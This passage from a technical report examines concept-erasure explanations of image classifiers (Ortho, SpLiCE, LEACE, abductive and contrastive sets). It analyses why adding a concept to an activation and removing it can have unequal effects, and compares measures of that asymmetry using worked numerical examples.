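Ortho is the same as ordinary projection when the concept directions are perpendicular. When they overlap, preserving the other concepts requires a longer step. With z = (1, 3) again, spots at (−0.6, 0.8), and a second concept, grass, at (0, 1), ordinary projection moves the activation by 1.8 and lowers the grass score from 3 to 1.56. Ortho keeps the grass score at 3 by moving to (4, 3), a step of length 3. The step gets longer as the concepts overlap more, and a long step may lead to an activation unlike any real one. Ortho preserves dot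 products but not cosines, so the cosine for grass falls from 0.95 to 0.6 as the vector gets longer.

The second method adapts SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, developed to describe images in words. SpLiCE approximates a CLIP image vector as a weighted sum of a few text vectors, usually 10 to 30 from a vocabulary of 15,000. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out, it looks for the weights w that minimise

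‖z − Cw‖² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

and Bhalla and colleagues also require every weight to be zero or positive. To erase a concept, Canizales and colleagues set its weight to zero and rebuild the vector from the remaining terms. This doesn't necessarily bring the concept's strength to zero. With stripes at (0.8, 0.6) and grass at (0, 1), the vector (1, 3) is 1.25 units of stripes plus 2.25 units of grass. Deleting the stripes term leaves (0, 2.25), whose projection on stripes is still 1.35, down from 2.6, because grass overlaps with stripes.

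Rebuilding the vector changes it even when nothing is erased. On VGG19, rebuilding alone changed the prediction so often that Canizales and colleagues left SpLiCE out of their tests on that network.

LEACE is the third method. It needs images with labels for each concept, and a new calculation for every combination of concepts.

All three depend on the translation back to the classifier's space, which doesn't always preserve the erasure. In one check, a linear detector in the classifier's space gave a set of images an average score of 0.92 for wheels, where 1 means present and 0 absent. After Canizales and colleagues erased wheels in CLIP's space and translated back, the score was still 0.79. Erasing ears instead lowered it to 0.84, so most of the drop had little to do with wheels. A check on ResNet18 went better, with the score for wings falling from 0.18 to −0.27. They count an erasure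 as successful if the score falls at all.

### Concepts that suffice and concepts that change the answer

Erasing one concept at a time can miss causes that work together. If either a mane or stripes would be enough for "zebra", erasing just one of them changes nothing. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for two kinds of sets:

- An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction. As long as these concepts stay, the prediction remains the same whichever others the method erases.
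- A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction while all other concepts stay.

A set is minimal if no smaller set contained in it would do, even if it isn't the smallest set overall. An image can have many explanations of both kinds. Suppose a network predicts "zebra" if the activation keeps stripes, or keeps both mane and savanna. The sufficient sets are {stripes} and {mane, savanna}, and the contrastive sets are {stripes, mane} and {stripes, savanna}. Every sufficient set shares a concept with every contrastive set, since otherwise erasing the contrastive set would leave the sufficient set intact and the prediction unchanged. One of the paper's search procedures uses this relationship to derive each kind of explanation from the other.

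Checking directly whether a set of concepts is sufficient is infeasible. With 300 concepts, confirming that one of them suffices means testing every way of keeping or erasing the other 299, about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is *monotonic*, meaning that if the prediction stays the same when some concepts are erased, restoring any of them won't change it. They can then erase all the concepts outside the set at once and run the head a single time. If the prediction stays the same, the set is sufficient.

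The assumption fails whenever an image contains strong evidence against its predicted class. Suppose that spots contribute +3 to the score for "dog" over "zebra", a muzzle +2 and stripes −4. The total is +1, so the network predicts a dog. With only spots kept, the score is +3, so {spots} passes the single test for sufficiency. But restoring stripes lowers the score to −1 and changes the prediction to zebra, whereas {spots, muzzle} is actually sufficient. Misclassified images are particularly likely to contain such evidence, because features of the true class are often still present.

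Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption in the paper's appendix, using Ortho erasure. For each group of images, they took the 50 explanations of each kind that applied to the most images and picked five images for each explanation. They then added random concepts to the set one at a time, up to ten, and checked whether it still passed the single test. Adding a concept means restoring it for a sufficient set and erasing it for a contrastive set. The table shows how often the sets still passed.

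| Network and images | Sufficient sets | Contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, deer | 88% | 89% |
| ResNet18, cars | 72% | 87% |
| ResNet18, annual crops | 71% | 72% |
| VGG19, cats | 75% | 76% |
| VGG19, annual crops | 99% | 79% |
| CLIP, horses mistaken for cars | too few images | 92% |
| ResNet18, misclassified trucks | 65% | 94% |
| ResNet18, rivers mistaken for annual crops | 53% | 90% |
| VGG19, deer mistaken for cars | too few images | 83% |
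| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | 99% | 80% |

Canizales and colleagues take these figures to support the assumption in "the great majority" of cases. That is fair for some rows, but for the rivers, restoring a few random concepts changed the prediction almost half the time. The test is deliberately hard, though. If the concepts to keep were chosen at random, about half would remain, so the activation would stay close to the original and the prediction usually wouldn't change.

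Canizales and colleagues prove that the minimal contrastive sets, at least, are the same with or without monotonicity, because if erasing some combination of concepts changes the prediction, those concepts themselves form a set that passes the single test. The proof applies to the definition but not to every search procedure. One procedure starts with a large set and drops concepts one at a time for as long as the prediction still changes. Without monotonicity, it can stop too early. For example, suppose erasing A, B and C together changes the prediction, and so does erasing A alone, but erasing any two of them does not. The procedure would then report all three as a minimal set.

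### Five classifiers, thousands of explanations

Canizales and colleagues applied the method to five classifiers and two datasets. RIVAL10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 2,000 images per class. EuroSAT has ten classes of satellite images, such as river and pasture, with 2,700 images per class. One classifier was CLIP itself, with a vocabulary of 150 concepts. The other four were a ResNet18 and a VGG19 for each dataset, with only the last layer retrained and vocabularies of 300 and 200 concepts.

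They explain groups of images with the same kind of outcome, such as lakes that the network mistakes for pasture, and call each group a *behavior*. They use at most 700 images per group. All the classifiers are more than 85% accurate, so most groups of mistakes have fewer than 100 images.

The searches often found hundreds of explanations per image, and for the lakes one search averaged more than 10,000 sufficient sets. Most explanations apply to only a few images, but a small number apply very widely. In each of the four groups in the main results, five or fewer explanations from at least one erasure method covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts covered more images than longer ones. To test whether explanations generalise, Canizales and colleagues split each group randomly in half and compared the most frequent explanations, up to five from each half. They report substantial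 overlap in most cases, which would be very unlikely by chance with thousands of candidates.

Full coverage is a modest result. The groups include only images whose prediction changes when the method erases the whole vocabulary, so they exclude images the vocabulary can't explain. The heads are also linear, so, as with CCE, an explanation that works for one lake image will tend to work for others, even if the mistakes had different causes. The overlap between the two halves shows that the explanations describe something stable about the classifier, but that could be a side effect of the erasure.

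### A changed prediction is not always a corrected one

The results are most plausible for the trucks that ResNet18 misclassified. With LEACE, erasing "civic" (presumably the Honda) changed the prediction for 75% of the images, "taxi" for 70% and "van" for 65%. This suggests that the network represented these trucks as too car-like. But the ranking depends on the erasure method. With SpLiCE, "van" came first at 65% and "civic" fell to 38%. With Ortho, "taxi" came first at 55%, followed by "whip" at 48%.

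The lakes are much harder to interpret. VGG19 mistook them for pasture, and with Ortho, erasing "sea" changed the prediction for all of them, even though one would expect removing the sea to make a picture look less like a lake. Erasing "mosquito" worked for 97%, and with LEACE, "smoke", "comet" and "dust" each worked for 100%. Since so many unrelated concepts have the same effect, the erasures probably share some change that has little to do with the concepts themselves. The translation between VGG19 and CLIP is a likely source. It compresses 4,096 dimensions into 512, and Canizales and colleagues found it less accurate than the one for ResNet18. When they translated to CLIP and back without erasing anything, the score for horns fell from 0.99 to 0.44.

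The new prediction may still be wrong. The formal definition of a contrastive explanation only requires the prediction to change, although a figure caption in Canizales and colleagues describes explanations of misclassified images as "concept-based repairs" that rectify the model's decision. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a lake image no longer classified as pasture could be classified as lake or as any of eight other wrong classes, and the reported percentages don't distinguish between these outcomes. A repair would require the head to predict the true class after the erasure, a condition that CCE includes in its loss. Checking this condition here would take no extra runs of the head, since each test already produces a new prediction.

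Erasing a concept from an activation also differs from removing it from the picture. Canizales and colleagues took correctly classified images and used an image generator to delete the concepts in a contrastive explanation, such as the sea and freight around a ship. The classifiers still gave the original class for 96% of the edited pictures, and the deleted concepts still had positive strength. The paper concludes that encoders may infer concepts from context, such as a sea from a ship. Overlapping vectors would produce the same result. If the text vector for "sea" resembles the one for "ship", any picture of a ship will have some "sea" strength. Under either explanation, erasing "sea" from the activation removes strength that remains after deleting the sea from the picture.

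### When erasing a concept adds it

Erasing a concept sets its strength to zero. If the strength is negative, such as −0.2, erasure raises it by 0.2 and moves the activation towards the concept, which counts as an addition under the definitions used here.

For the zebra, suppose that (0.8, −0.6) is the direction for savanna. The activation (1, 3) has a projection of −1 on it, so projecting out savanna gives

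(1, 3) − (−1)(0.8, −0.6) = (1.8, 2.4)

The edit added a unit of savanna, which raises the logit gap from −1 to +1.2 and changes the prediction to zebra. The more natural reading is that there was too little savanna. A report that "erasing savanna corrects the mistake" would instead suggest that a savanna in the background had misled the network.

In the published results, erasing a concept sometimes adds it. "Board" had negative strength in all of ResNet18's correctly classified annual crops, so erasing it with Ortho added "board" each time, and every prediction changed. This is probably common because Canizales and colleagues subtract the average image vector before measuring strength. A concept's average strength is then close to zero, and an image without a rare concept will usually have slightly negative strength for it. Erasing the whole vocabulary therefore removes some concepts and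 adds many others.

LEACE has the same property for a different reason. It sets each image's measured amount of the concept to the average over all images, so an image that starts below the average gains some. If half the images are striped, an unstriped horse ends up measuring halfway between unstriped and striped.

The sign of the strength also complicates the monotonicity assumption. Restoring an erased concept with negative strength moves the activation away from that concept, so the assumption covers removals as well as additions.

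A negative strength may not mean anything. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because, although "day" has an opposite in "night", most concepts, such as "tiger", have none. Even where an antonym exists, they found that its CLIP vector doesn't point the opposite way. Some networks have neurons that respond to the absence of something, but a negative cosine with a text vector is not evidence of such a neuron. Canizales and colleagues instead treat negative concepts as informative. They suggest, for example, that a low strength for "velvet" helps show that "bay" refers to water and not to the colour of a horse. They don't test this against the simpler possibility that the two text vectors happen to balance each other.

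The explanations include the sign of each concept, so a reader can tell what "erase" means in each case. "Erase board (−)" means adding board until its strength reaches zero, while "erase taxi (+)" means removing taxi in the ordinary sense.

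## Why adding and removing are not mirror images

When Canizales and colleagues erased "board" from pictures whose strength for that concept was negative, the edit added "board" instead. This difference between adding and removing came from the formula for the edit, but other differences come from the network. To tell the two kinds apart, it helps to start with a case where adding and removing don't differ.

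### The linear case

Suppose that the head is linear. Let q be its weights for the true class minus its weights for the wrong class, so the logit gap is q · a plus a constant. Moving the activation δ units along a concept direction v, forwards or backwards, changes the gap as follows:

gap(a + δv) − gap(a) = δ (q · v)

gap(a − δv) − gap(a) = −δ (q · v)

The two changes are equal and opposite for every activation, every concept and every size of step. In the zebra example, the gap starts at −1 and each unit of stripes raises it by 1, so adding a unit brings the gap to 0 and removing one brings it to −2. The same proof covers a weighted sum of concepts, because that sum is also a single vector.

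CCE's published setting is such a case, because Abid and colleagues edit the activation just before ResNet18's last layer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* provides two more with its ResNet18 and VGG19 classifiers, where the translation between the classifier and CLIP is also linear apart from a constant. If an experiment on one of these networks finds that adding a concept has more effect than removing it, the difference must come from the step sizes, the choice of images or the scoring method.

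The proof applies only to edits made after the encoder. Painting stripes onto a horse or out of a zebra changes the image before it reaches the encoder, whose nonlinear layers may respond very differently to the two changes.

### Differences from outside the network

Converting logits to probabilities is enough to make adding and removing a concept look asymmetric. The table shows the zebra example again, with one unit of stripes or spots added or removed.

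| Edit | Logit gap | Zebra probability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 27% | |
| Add stripes | 0 | 50% | +23 |
| Remove stripes | −2 | 12% | −15 |
| Add spots | −3 | 5% | −22 |
| Remove spots | +1 | 73% | +46 |

Adding and removing a concept change the gap by equal and opposite amounts, +1 and −1 for stripes and −2 and +2 for spots. But the true class's probability changes more when stripes are added than when they are removed, and more when spots are removed than when they are added. This is because the softmax curve is steepest where the two classes are tied and flattens out on either side. With two classes and a misclassified image, a step that helps the true class therefore always changes its probability more than an equal step in the opposite direction.

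Counting changed predictions has a similar effect. Adding slightly more than one unit of stripes corrects the zebra, but removing stripes can't change the prediction, which is already "dog". An experimenter therefore has to test removal on photographs that the network classifies correctly, and their gaps may be much larger. If a zebra photograph has a gap of +4, the prediction stays "zebra" until the experimenter has removed four units. If adding two units corrected most mistakes and removing two units spoiled few correct predictions, the reason could be that the mistakes were closer to the decision threshold.

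How far an edit can go in each direction also depends on how much of the concept the image already contains. Suppose real photographs have projections on the stripes direction between 2 and 5. The faintly striped zebra has a projection of 2.6, so an edit that stays within this range can add 2.4 units but remove only 0.6. Such edits can raise the gap by 2.4 and lower it by 0.6, even though the head is equally sensitive in both directions. For a boldly striped zebra with a projection of 4.8, an edit can remove much more than it can add.

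CCE's validity bounds are stricter. By default, they allow each concept to change in only one direction for a given image, so the additions and removals CCE reports for a concept come from different images. Abid and colleagues also describe a looser version with an offset κ, which forbids adding a concept only if its margin is above κ and removing it only if its margin is below −κ. They suggest the average positive margin as a possible value for κ. In the earlier worked example, the margin for dots was 0.5, so with κ = 0.6 CCE could remove up to 0.917 units, raising the gap by up to 2.2, or add up to 0.583 units, lowering it by up to 1.4. The two limits differ because the image isn't in the middle of the range of observed margins.

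The experimenter also chooses the size of an addition, whereas the size of an erasure depends on how much of the concept the image already has. The zebra's projection on spots is 1.8, so projecting out spots raises the gap by 3.6, while adding one unit of spots lowers it by 2. The erasure has a larger effect because it is 1.8 times as long, not because the classifier responds more strongly to losing spots than to gaining them. For a photograph with a projection of 0.3, erasing spots would change the gap by only 0.6, and adding one unit would seem more effective. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations*, the closest thing to an addition is restoring an erased concept, which can only bring back the amount the image originally had.

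Editing the picture instead of the activation creates a different problem. Removing something from a photograph leaves a region to fill, and the filling may introduce new concepts, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Missing?*, a study of neurons activated by absent concepts. To remove a car from a driveway, for example, the experimenter has to decide what was behind it. Adding a car also covers part of the picture, but the experimenter can put it where it covers little of interest.

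### Differences inside the network

With nonlinear layers after the edit, equal and opposite steps can have unequal effects even on the logits. Consider a rectified unit, a common building block of image classifiers, whose output is

max(0, h − 0.5)

where h is its input. At h = 0.6 the output is 0.1. Adding 0.4 to h raises the output to 0.5, an increase of 0.4. Removing 0.4 lowers the output to 0, a decrease of only 0.1. The first 0.1 of the removal switches the unit off, and the remaining 0.3 has no effect.

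The asymmetry depends on where the unit starts and how long the step is. At h = 1, adding or removing 0.4 changes the output by 0.4. At h = 0.6, a step of 0.05 is also symmetric. A head made of linear layers and rectified units responds symmetrically until one of the steps is long enough to switch a unit on or off. TCAV can't detect this kind of asymmetry because it measures the effect of a tiny step. A concept with a modest TCAV sensitivity could therefore have a large effect when added and almost none when removed.

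Adding a concept is not always the stronger edit when units are rectified. If the unit's output counts against the true class, adding the concept lowers the gap by more than removing it raises the gap. Two layers can also impose a ceiling instead of a floor. The function 1 − max(0, 1 − h) stops rising at h = 1, so at h = 0.9, adding 0.4 to h raises the function by 0.1, while subtracting 0.4 lowers it by 0.4.

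Units that combine several concepts produce a more striking asymmetry, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes for language models. Activation patching runs a model on two prompts and copies some activations from one run into the other. Copying from a normal run into a corrupted one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the model's behaviour, and copying the other way shows which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests are not mirror images.

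Their example also applies to concepts. Suppose one unit in the head responds only if stripes *and* hooves are present, and another responds if stripes *or* hooves are present.

| Edit | "And" unit | "Or" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Add stripes to an image with neither | no change | switches on |
| Remove stripes from an image with both | switches off | no change |

An experimenter who only removed concepts would conclude that stripes matter to the first unit but not the second, and one who only added them would conclude the opposite. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives a formal version of this result. Tests that break a model's behaviour find every input to an "and" gate but not to an "or" gate, and tests that restore it do the reverse. Both kinds of test find all the inputs to a third type, the "adder" gate, which corresponds to the linear head.

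Networks can also compensate for a removal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that become active when another component stops working. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a component revealed only about 30% of its contribution.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) measured a related asymmetry in language models by adding and subtracting directions for personality traits. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening a trait made the text incoherent at smaller steps, and more abruptly, than suppressing it, possibly because strengthening takes the activations out of their usual range sooner. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, didn't show quite the same asymmetry, so the result depends partly on the choice of measure. These results don't establish how large the asymmetry is in image classifiers, where it has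 to be measured for each network and layer.

### Neurons that respond to an absence

A classifier can also treat the absence of something as evidence. Hesse and colleagues say that a neuron *encodes the absence* of a concept if putting the concept into an otherwise unchanged input lowers the neuron's activation:

f(x with the concept) < f(x without the concept)

A neuron whose activation doesn't depend on stripes doesn't meet this definition, even though it may be active in many pictures without them. The definition also applies to directions if we use the projection onto the direction instead of the neuron's activation. Nicolson and colleagues' CAV for red, which pointed away from blue, may therefore encode the absence of blue as well as the presence of red.

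Such a neuron needs a negative weight on whatever detects the concept and something that keeps it active when the concept is missing, which could be another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. For example, let m be the amount of mane and s the amount of stripes. The unit max(0, m − s) responds to a mane without stripes, which would be useful evidence for a horse. With m = 1 and s = 0, adding one unit of stripes switches it off, but removing stripes does nothing because there are none. With m = 1 and s = 1, removing the stripes switches it on, but adding more does nothing because it is already off.

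This means that the evidence a network draws from an absence becomes visible only when someone adds the missing concept. But a network can encode an absence and still respond symmetrically to adding and removing the concept. If a linear head gives stripes a negative weight for "dog", the dog logit encodes the absence of stripes, yet adding and subtracting stripes have equal and opposite effects. CCE's weights don't identify this case either, because the weight for stripes would be the same whether adding them corrected a mistake by raising the zebra logit or by lowering the dog logit.

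Standard explanation methods tend to miss encoded absences. Saliency maps and other attribution methods can only mark pixels, and a missing concept has no pixels to mark. If a network recognises Irish setters partly by the absence of another breed's snout, that snout won't appear in the setter photographs used to study the class. Many attribution methods also discard the sign of a region's effect, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Feature visualisation looks for images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and those images leave out whatever suppresses the neuron.

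Hesse and colleagues make a simple change to each method. *Non-target attribution* explains the score for one class using images of other classes. If stripes count against "horse", the stripes in a picture of a zebra should get a negative attribution for "horse". *Feature visualisation through minimisation* looks for the inputs or image patches that lower a neuron's activation the most. It measures the activation before rectification, which would set both a strongly suppressed neuron and an inactive one to zero.

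Both changes were first tried on a hand-built motion detector. A small network was then trained to decide whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. In the trained network, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on the detector for red and blue and a negative weight on the detector for green. Inserting a green pixel lowered that output's average value from 0.22 to −0.11. Standard attribution marked only the red and blue pixels, while non-target attribution marked the green one. A counterfactual method that swaps regions between two pictures also found the green pixel, but it couldn't show whether the network relied on the pixel's presence, its absence or both. Corrections made with concept vectors don't show this either.

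For networks trained on ImageNet, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel or neuron in the final layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation.

| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
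| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

Pasting the least activating patches into a photograph lowered the activation. Random patches had little effect, so the drop wasn't just due to pasting something in. Adding content to a photograph can therefore reduce an activation. In ResNet-50, the effect was strong in the first and last of the four blocks tested and weaker in the middle two. The figures for the Vision Transformer use the lowest value at any position instead of an average over positions.

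The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the Vision Transformer. This shows that something suppresses nearly every channel, but people may not be able to name it. Some examples are easy to interpret. In ResNet-50, a channel that matters for recognising Border Collies responds to parts of that breed, and features of Leonbergers, another breed, suppress it. However, Hesse and colleagues chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand for each picture in the paper, and acknowledge that this can make a channel look more consistent than it is.

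They also tested whether encoded absences affect predictions. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted the eight patches that activated it least around the image's border. This changed 84% of the predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch from a Leonberger, for example, also adds evidence for "Leonberger". When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the patches changed 8.2% of predictions, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Most of the original effect therefore depended on activations that the patches raised. The remaining difference is small but real, and it may underestimate the role of absences because the patches targeted only one channel per image.

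A test on skin images shows why absences matter for repair. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images where every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant lesion did. One repair method, "presence debiasing", penalised the patch's influence on the benign score. Another, "presence and absence debiasing", also penalised its influence on the malignant score. The table shows average accuracy on three versions of the test images.

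| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Presence debiasing | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Presence and absence debiasing | 89% | 81% | 59% |

After presence debiasing, the patch no longer raised the benign score much, but it still lowered the malignant score. Penalising both effects brought accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias. This network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. That 43% is a large improvement on the 17% for presence debiasing, but Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the method successfully removed the bias seems too strong. They chose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on unbiased images, which favours the middle column.

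Some activation functions, such as tanh and leaky ReLU, pass on negative values, so a neuron followed by one of these could represent a concept's presence with a negative value and its absence with a positive one. Minimising that neuron's activation would then produce pictures of the concept. The same ambiguity applies to concept directions, so subtracting a direction removes the concept only if the direction has the right sign and negative values indicate the concept's absence.

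### Strong scores and weak scores

Even when the sign is right, low measurements of a concept may be unreliable. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *transformers*, networks that divide an image into patches and give each patch its own activation. They projected these activations on concept directions and compared patches that showed the concept with patches from images without it. Even at the best layer, on average only about 40% of the patches showing the concept scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. The scores of the rest largely overlapped with those from images without the concept. But most images with the concept had at least one patch with a very high score.

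A detector that uses only the highest-scoring patch therefore works well. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, its F1 score was 0.83, where 1 means no missed concepts and no false alarms. Averaging over all patches gave 0.67, and asking the model directly whether the concept was present gave 0.69. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5 to 10% of the patches showing the concept exceeded the threshold. Goldberg and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different patches. They prove that an attention component aligned with a concept can widen the gaps between high scores faster than the gaps between ordinary ones. The choice of threshold made little difference for sparse autoencoder features, however.

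A very high score is thus good evidence that a concept is present, but a low score for a single patch is poor evidence that it is absent. This matters more for removal than for addition, because erasing a concept patch by patch requires estimating how much of it each patch contains, and for most patches that estimate may be largely noise. Adding a fixed amount requires no such estimate, unless the method also checks whether the concept is already there. The lack of any high-scoring patch in a whole image is better evidence that the concept is absent, as the detector's results show.

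The finding is about how well a score indicates what is in the picture. It doesn't imply that networks ignore absences, because an encoded absence is about how a missing concept affects later computation. Negative scores don't show an encoded absence either. The scores of patches without the concept were centred near zero, so roughly half would be negative even if the network made no use of the absence. Goldberg and colleagues tested detection and localisation, not edits, so their results don't show whether adding a concept changes predictions more than removing it. They also studied only transformers, and a convolutional network such as ResNet18 may not have the same pattern of scores.

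## How the asymmetry is measured

There appears to be no standard measure for comparing the effect of adding a concept to an image classifier's activation with the effect of removing it. Published measures either cover only one of the two edits or come from research on language models.

The closest is an index in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which compares how easily a language model's choices shift in two opposite directions. In its worked example, a model favours a young person over an old one 60% of the time. An influence towards "young" raises this to 80%, while an influence towards "old" raises the old person's share from 40% to only 45%. In log-odds, the shifts are

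s(young) = ln(0.80/0.20) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.98

s(old) = ln(0.45/0.55) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.20

The index divides the difference between the shifts by their total size:

(s(old) − s(young)) / (|s(old)| + |s(young)| + 0.01) = −0.66

If A is the rise in the difference between two logits when a concept is added, and R is the fall when the same dose is removed, the asymmetry index is (A − R) / (|A| + |R| + 0.01). A value of 0 means that the model shifts equally easily in both directions, and the 0.01 keeps the index stable when both shifts are tiny. The index carries over to classifiers because, with two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits.

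Research on image classifiers has come close to comparing the effects of adding and removing a concept on the same decision. *Cause and Effect* (2021) scores separately whether a class needs a concept and whether it needs the concept's absence. It tests these scores on handwritten digits, where particular shades of blue and red appear only on the digit one. The colours are necessary for "one", and their absence is necessary for every other digit. But the two scores describe different classes, so they don't compare adding and removing the colours for the same decision. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) measures how deleting a concept affects the choice between two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound, and notes that one could define increases along a concept direction in the same way.

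Papers use similar terms for different tests. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports separate necessity and sufficiency rates for concepts in vision-language models. Its sufficiency test replaces the picture with a grey image, restores the concept's part of the activation, and checks whether the correct answer returns. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), "necessity" means that changing an absent concept should not change the output, so a model that met this criterion would be asymmetric by design. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) uses "asymmetry" to describe a model mistaking one class for another more often than the reverse, which does not involve editing concepts.

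### Five candidate measures

The *difference in correction rates* is the percentage of errors that adding a concept corrects, minus the percentage that removing the same dose corrects. This simple measure has no published source. Its weakness is that it depends on how close each error was to the decision threshold.

The *ratio of smallest doses* compares the smallest amounts of addition and removal that change a prediction. The ratio is also constructed for this report, but *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures such doses for features of a language model. It only strengthens features and leaves suppression for later work. For each feature, it tests strengths from 0.25 to 20 to find the smallest that raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. If none does, the paper records the dose as "above 20" instead of dropping the feature. An experiment on classifiers should also record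 such cases, since dropping the images that an edit can't correct would make a weak edit look strong.

A single ratio may also mix two properties. Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency (how little of it has an effect) from its efficacy (how large the effect can become). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) argues that one gain ratio can't identify both when researchers steer language-model agents.

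The *second difference* comes from numerical analysis, where it measures curvature. If f is the difference between two logits and v is a concept direction, it is

f(a + δv) + f(a − δv) − 2f(a)

The second difference equals A − R, the numerator of the index above, and is zero for every linear head. It must be calculated from logits, because the softmax creates its own asymmetry. With probabilities, a unit of stripes in the first zebra example would give a second difference of 8 percentage points, even though the head is linear.

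*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) plots a related curve for language models. It measures the difference between two logits at seven doses from −1.5 to +1.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reduces the same curve to the slope of a fitted line, which hides any asymmetry. Because the doses are symmetric around zero, the slope is

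Σ δ [m(δ) − m(−δ)] / (2 Σ δ²)

where m is the average logit difference and the sums run over the positive doses. Only the difference between each positive dose and its negative counterpart matters. A curve that rises by 2 per unit of addition and stays flat under removal has a slope of 1, the same as a straight line that rises by 1 per unit throughout. The second paper also reports the share of samples that move in the wrong direction, which is useful because opposite effects can cancel in an average.

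The *negative share* of the corrective weights is the total size of the negative weights divided by the total size of all weights. It is a poor measure of the network because it also depends on the penalties. For the photograph with stripes and dots used to illustrate CCE, different penalties gave shares of 47%, 61% and 100%, although the head was linear and the photograph was the same each time.

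*Net corrections* are the errors an edit corrects minus the errors it causes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this number for several edits to an image classifier. *ESSI* (2026), which removes concepts from generated pictures, explains why both parts matter. An edit can score perfectly on removing the concept by replacing the picture with noise, or on preserving everything else by leaving the picture unchanged.

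### Ten invented photographs

These measures can disagree about the same data. Each number in the invented table below is the zebra logit minus the dog logit, so the network predicts "zebra" when the number is positive.

| Image | True class | Remove one unit of stripes | No edit | Add one unit of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zebra | −1.0 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 2 | Zebra | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.2 |
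| 3 | Zebra | −2.8 | −2.4 | −1.0 |
| 4 | Zebra | +0.6 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| 5 | Zebra | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| 6 | Dog | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| 7 | Dog | +0.5 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| 8 | Dog | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 9 | Dog | −1.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 10 | Dog | −2.9 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

Without an edit, the network misclassifies six images (1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8). Adding stripes corrects images 1 and 2 but makes the network classify the dog in image 9 as a zebra. Removing stripes corrects image 6 and causes no new errors. Addition therefore has the higher correction rate, 33% against 17%, but each edit has a net gain of one correct image.

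On average, adding stripes raises the logit difference by 1.32 and removing them lowers it by 0.52. The average second difference is 0.80 and the index is 0.80/1.85 = 0.43, so the head responds more strongly to adding stripes than to removing them.

If image 7 had started at +0.3 instead of +0.9 and the head had responded to each edit as before, removing stripes would have corrected two errors. The correction rates would have been equal, but removal would have had two net corrections and addition one. The second difference and the index would not have changed, because they measure how the head responds, not how close the images are to the threshold. Net corrections are better for judging whether an edit is useful on a given set of images, but they are weak evidence of whether the network itself is asymmetric.

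The smallest doses that correct the errors are harder to compare. If the logit difference changes linearly with the dose, image 1 needs 0.43 units of addition, image 2 needs 0.86, and image 3 needs more than one. Image 6 needs 0.75 units of removal, and images 7 and 8 need more than one. The median is 0.86 for addition and more than one for removal, so the experiment gives only a lower limit for the ratio of removal to addition. The two doses also come from different images, since adding stripes can't correct a dog that the network mistakes for a zebra.

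### Matching the doses

All of these comparisons require a rule for when an addition and a removal are the same size. The zebra in the earlier example has the activation (1, 3) and a projection of 2.6 on stripes. Each unit of stripes changes the logit gap by 1, and real photographs have projections between 2 and 5. The table applies three possible rules to this image.

| Rule | Units added | Units removed | Change in gap from adding | Change in gap from removing |
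|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal vector length | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Halfway to the limit of the observed range | 1.2 | 0.3 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Equal change in cosine similarity to stripes | 1 | 0.56 | +1 | −0.56 |

The head is linear, so all of the asymmetry in the last two rows comes from the matching rule. The image starts near the bottom of the range, so moving halfway to the upper limit is a larger change than moving halfway to the lower one. Cosine similarity changes unevenly because adding stripes also makes the activation vector longer. Adding one unit raises the similarity from 0.82 to 0.89, while removing one unit lowers it from 0.82 to 0.66.

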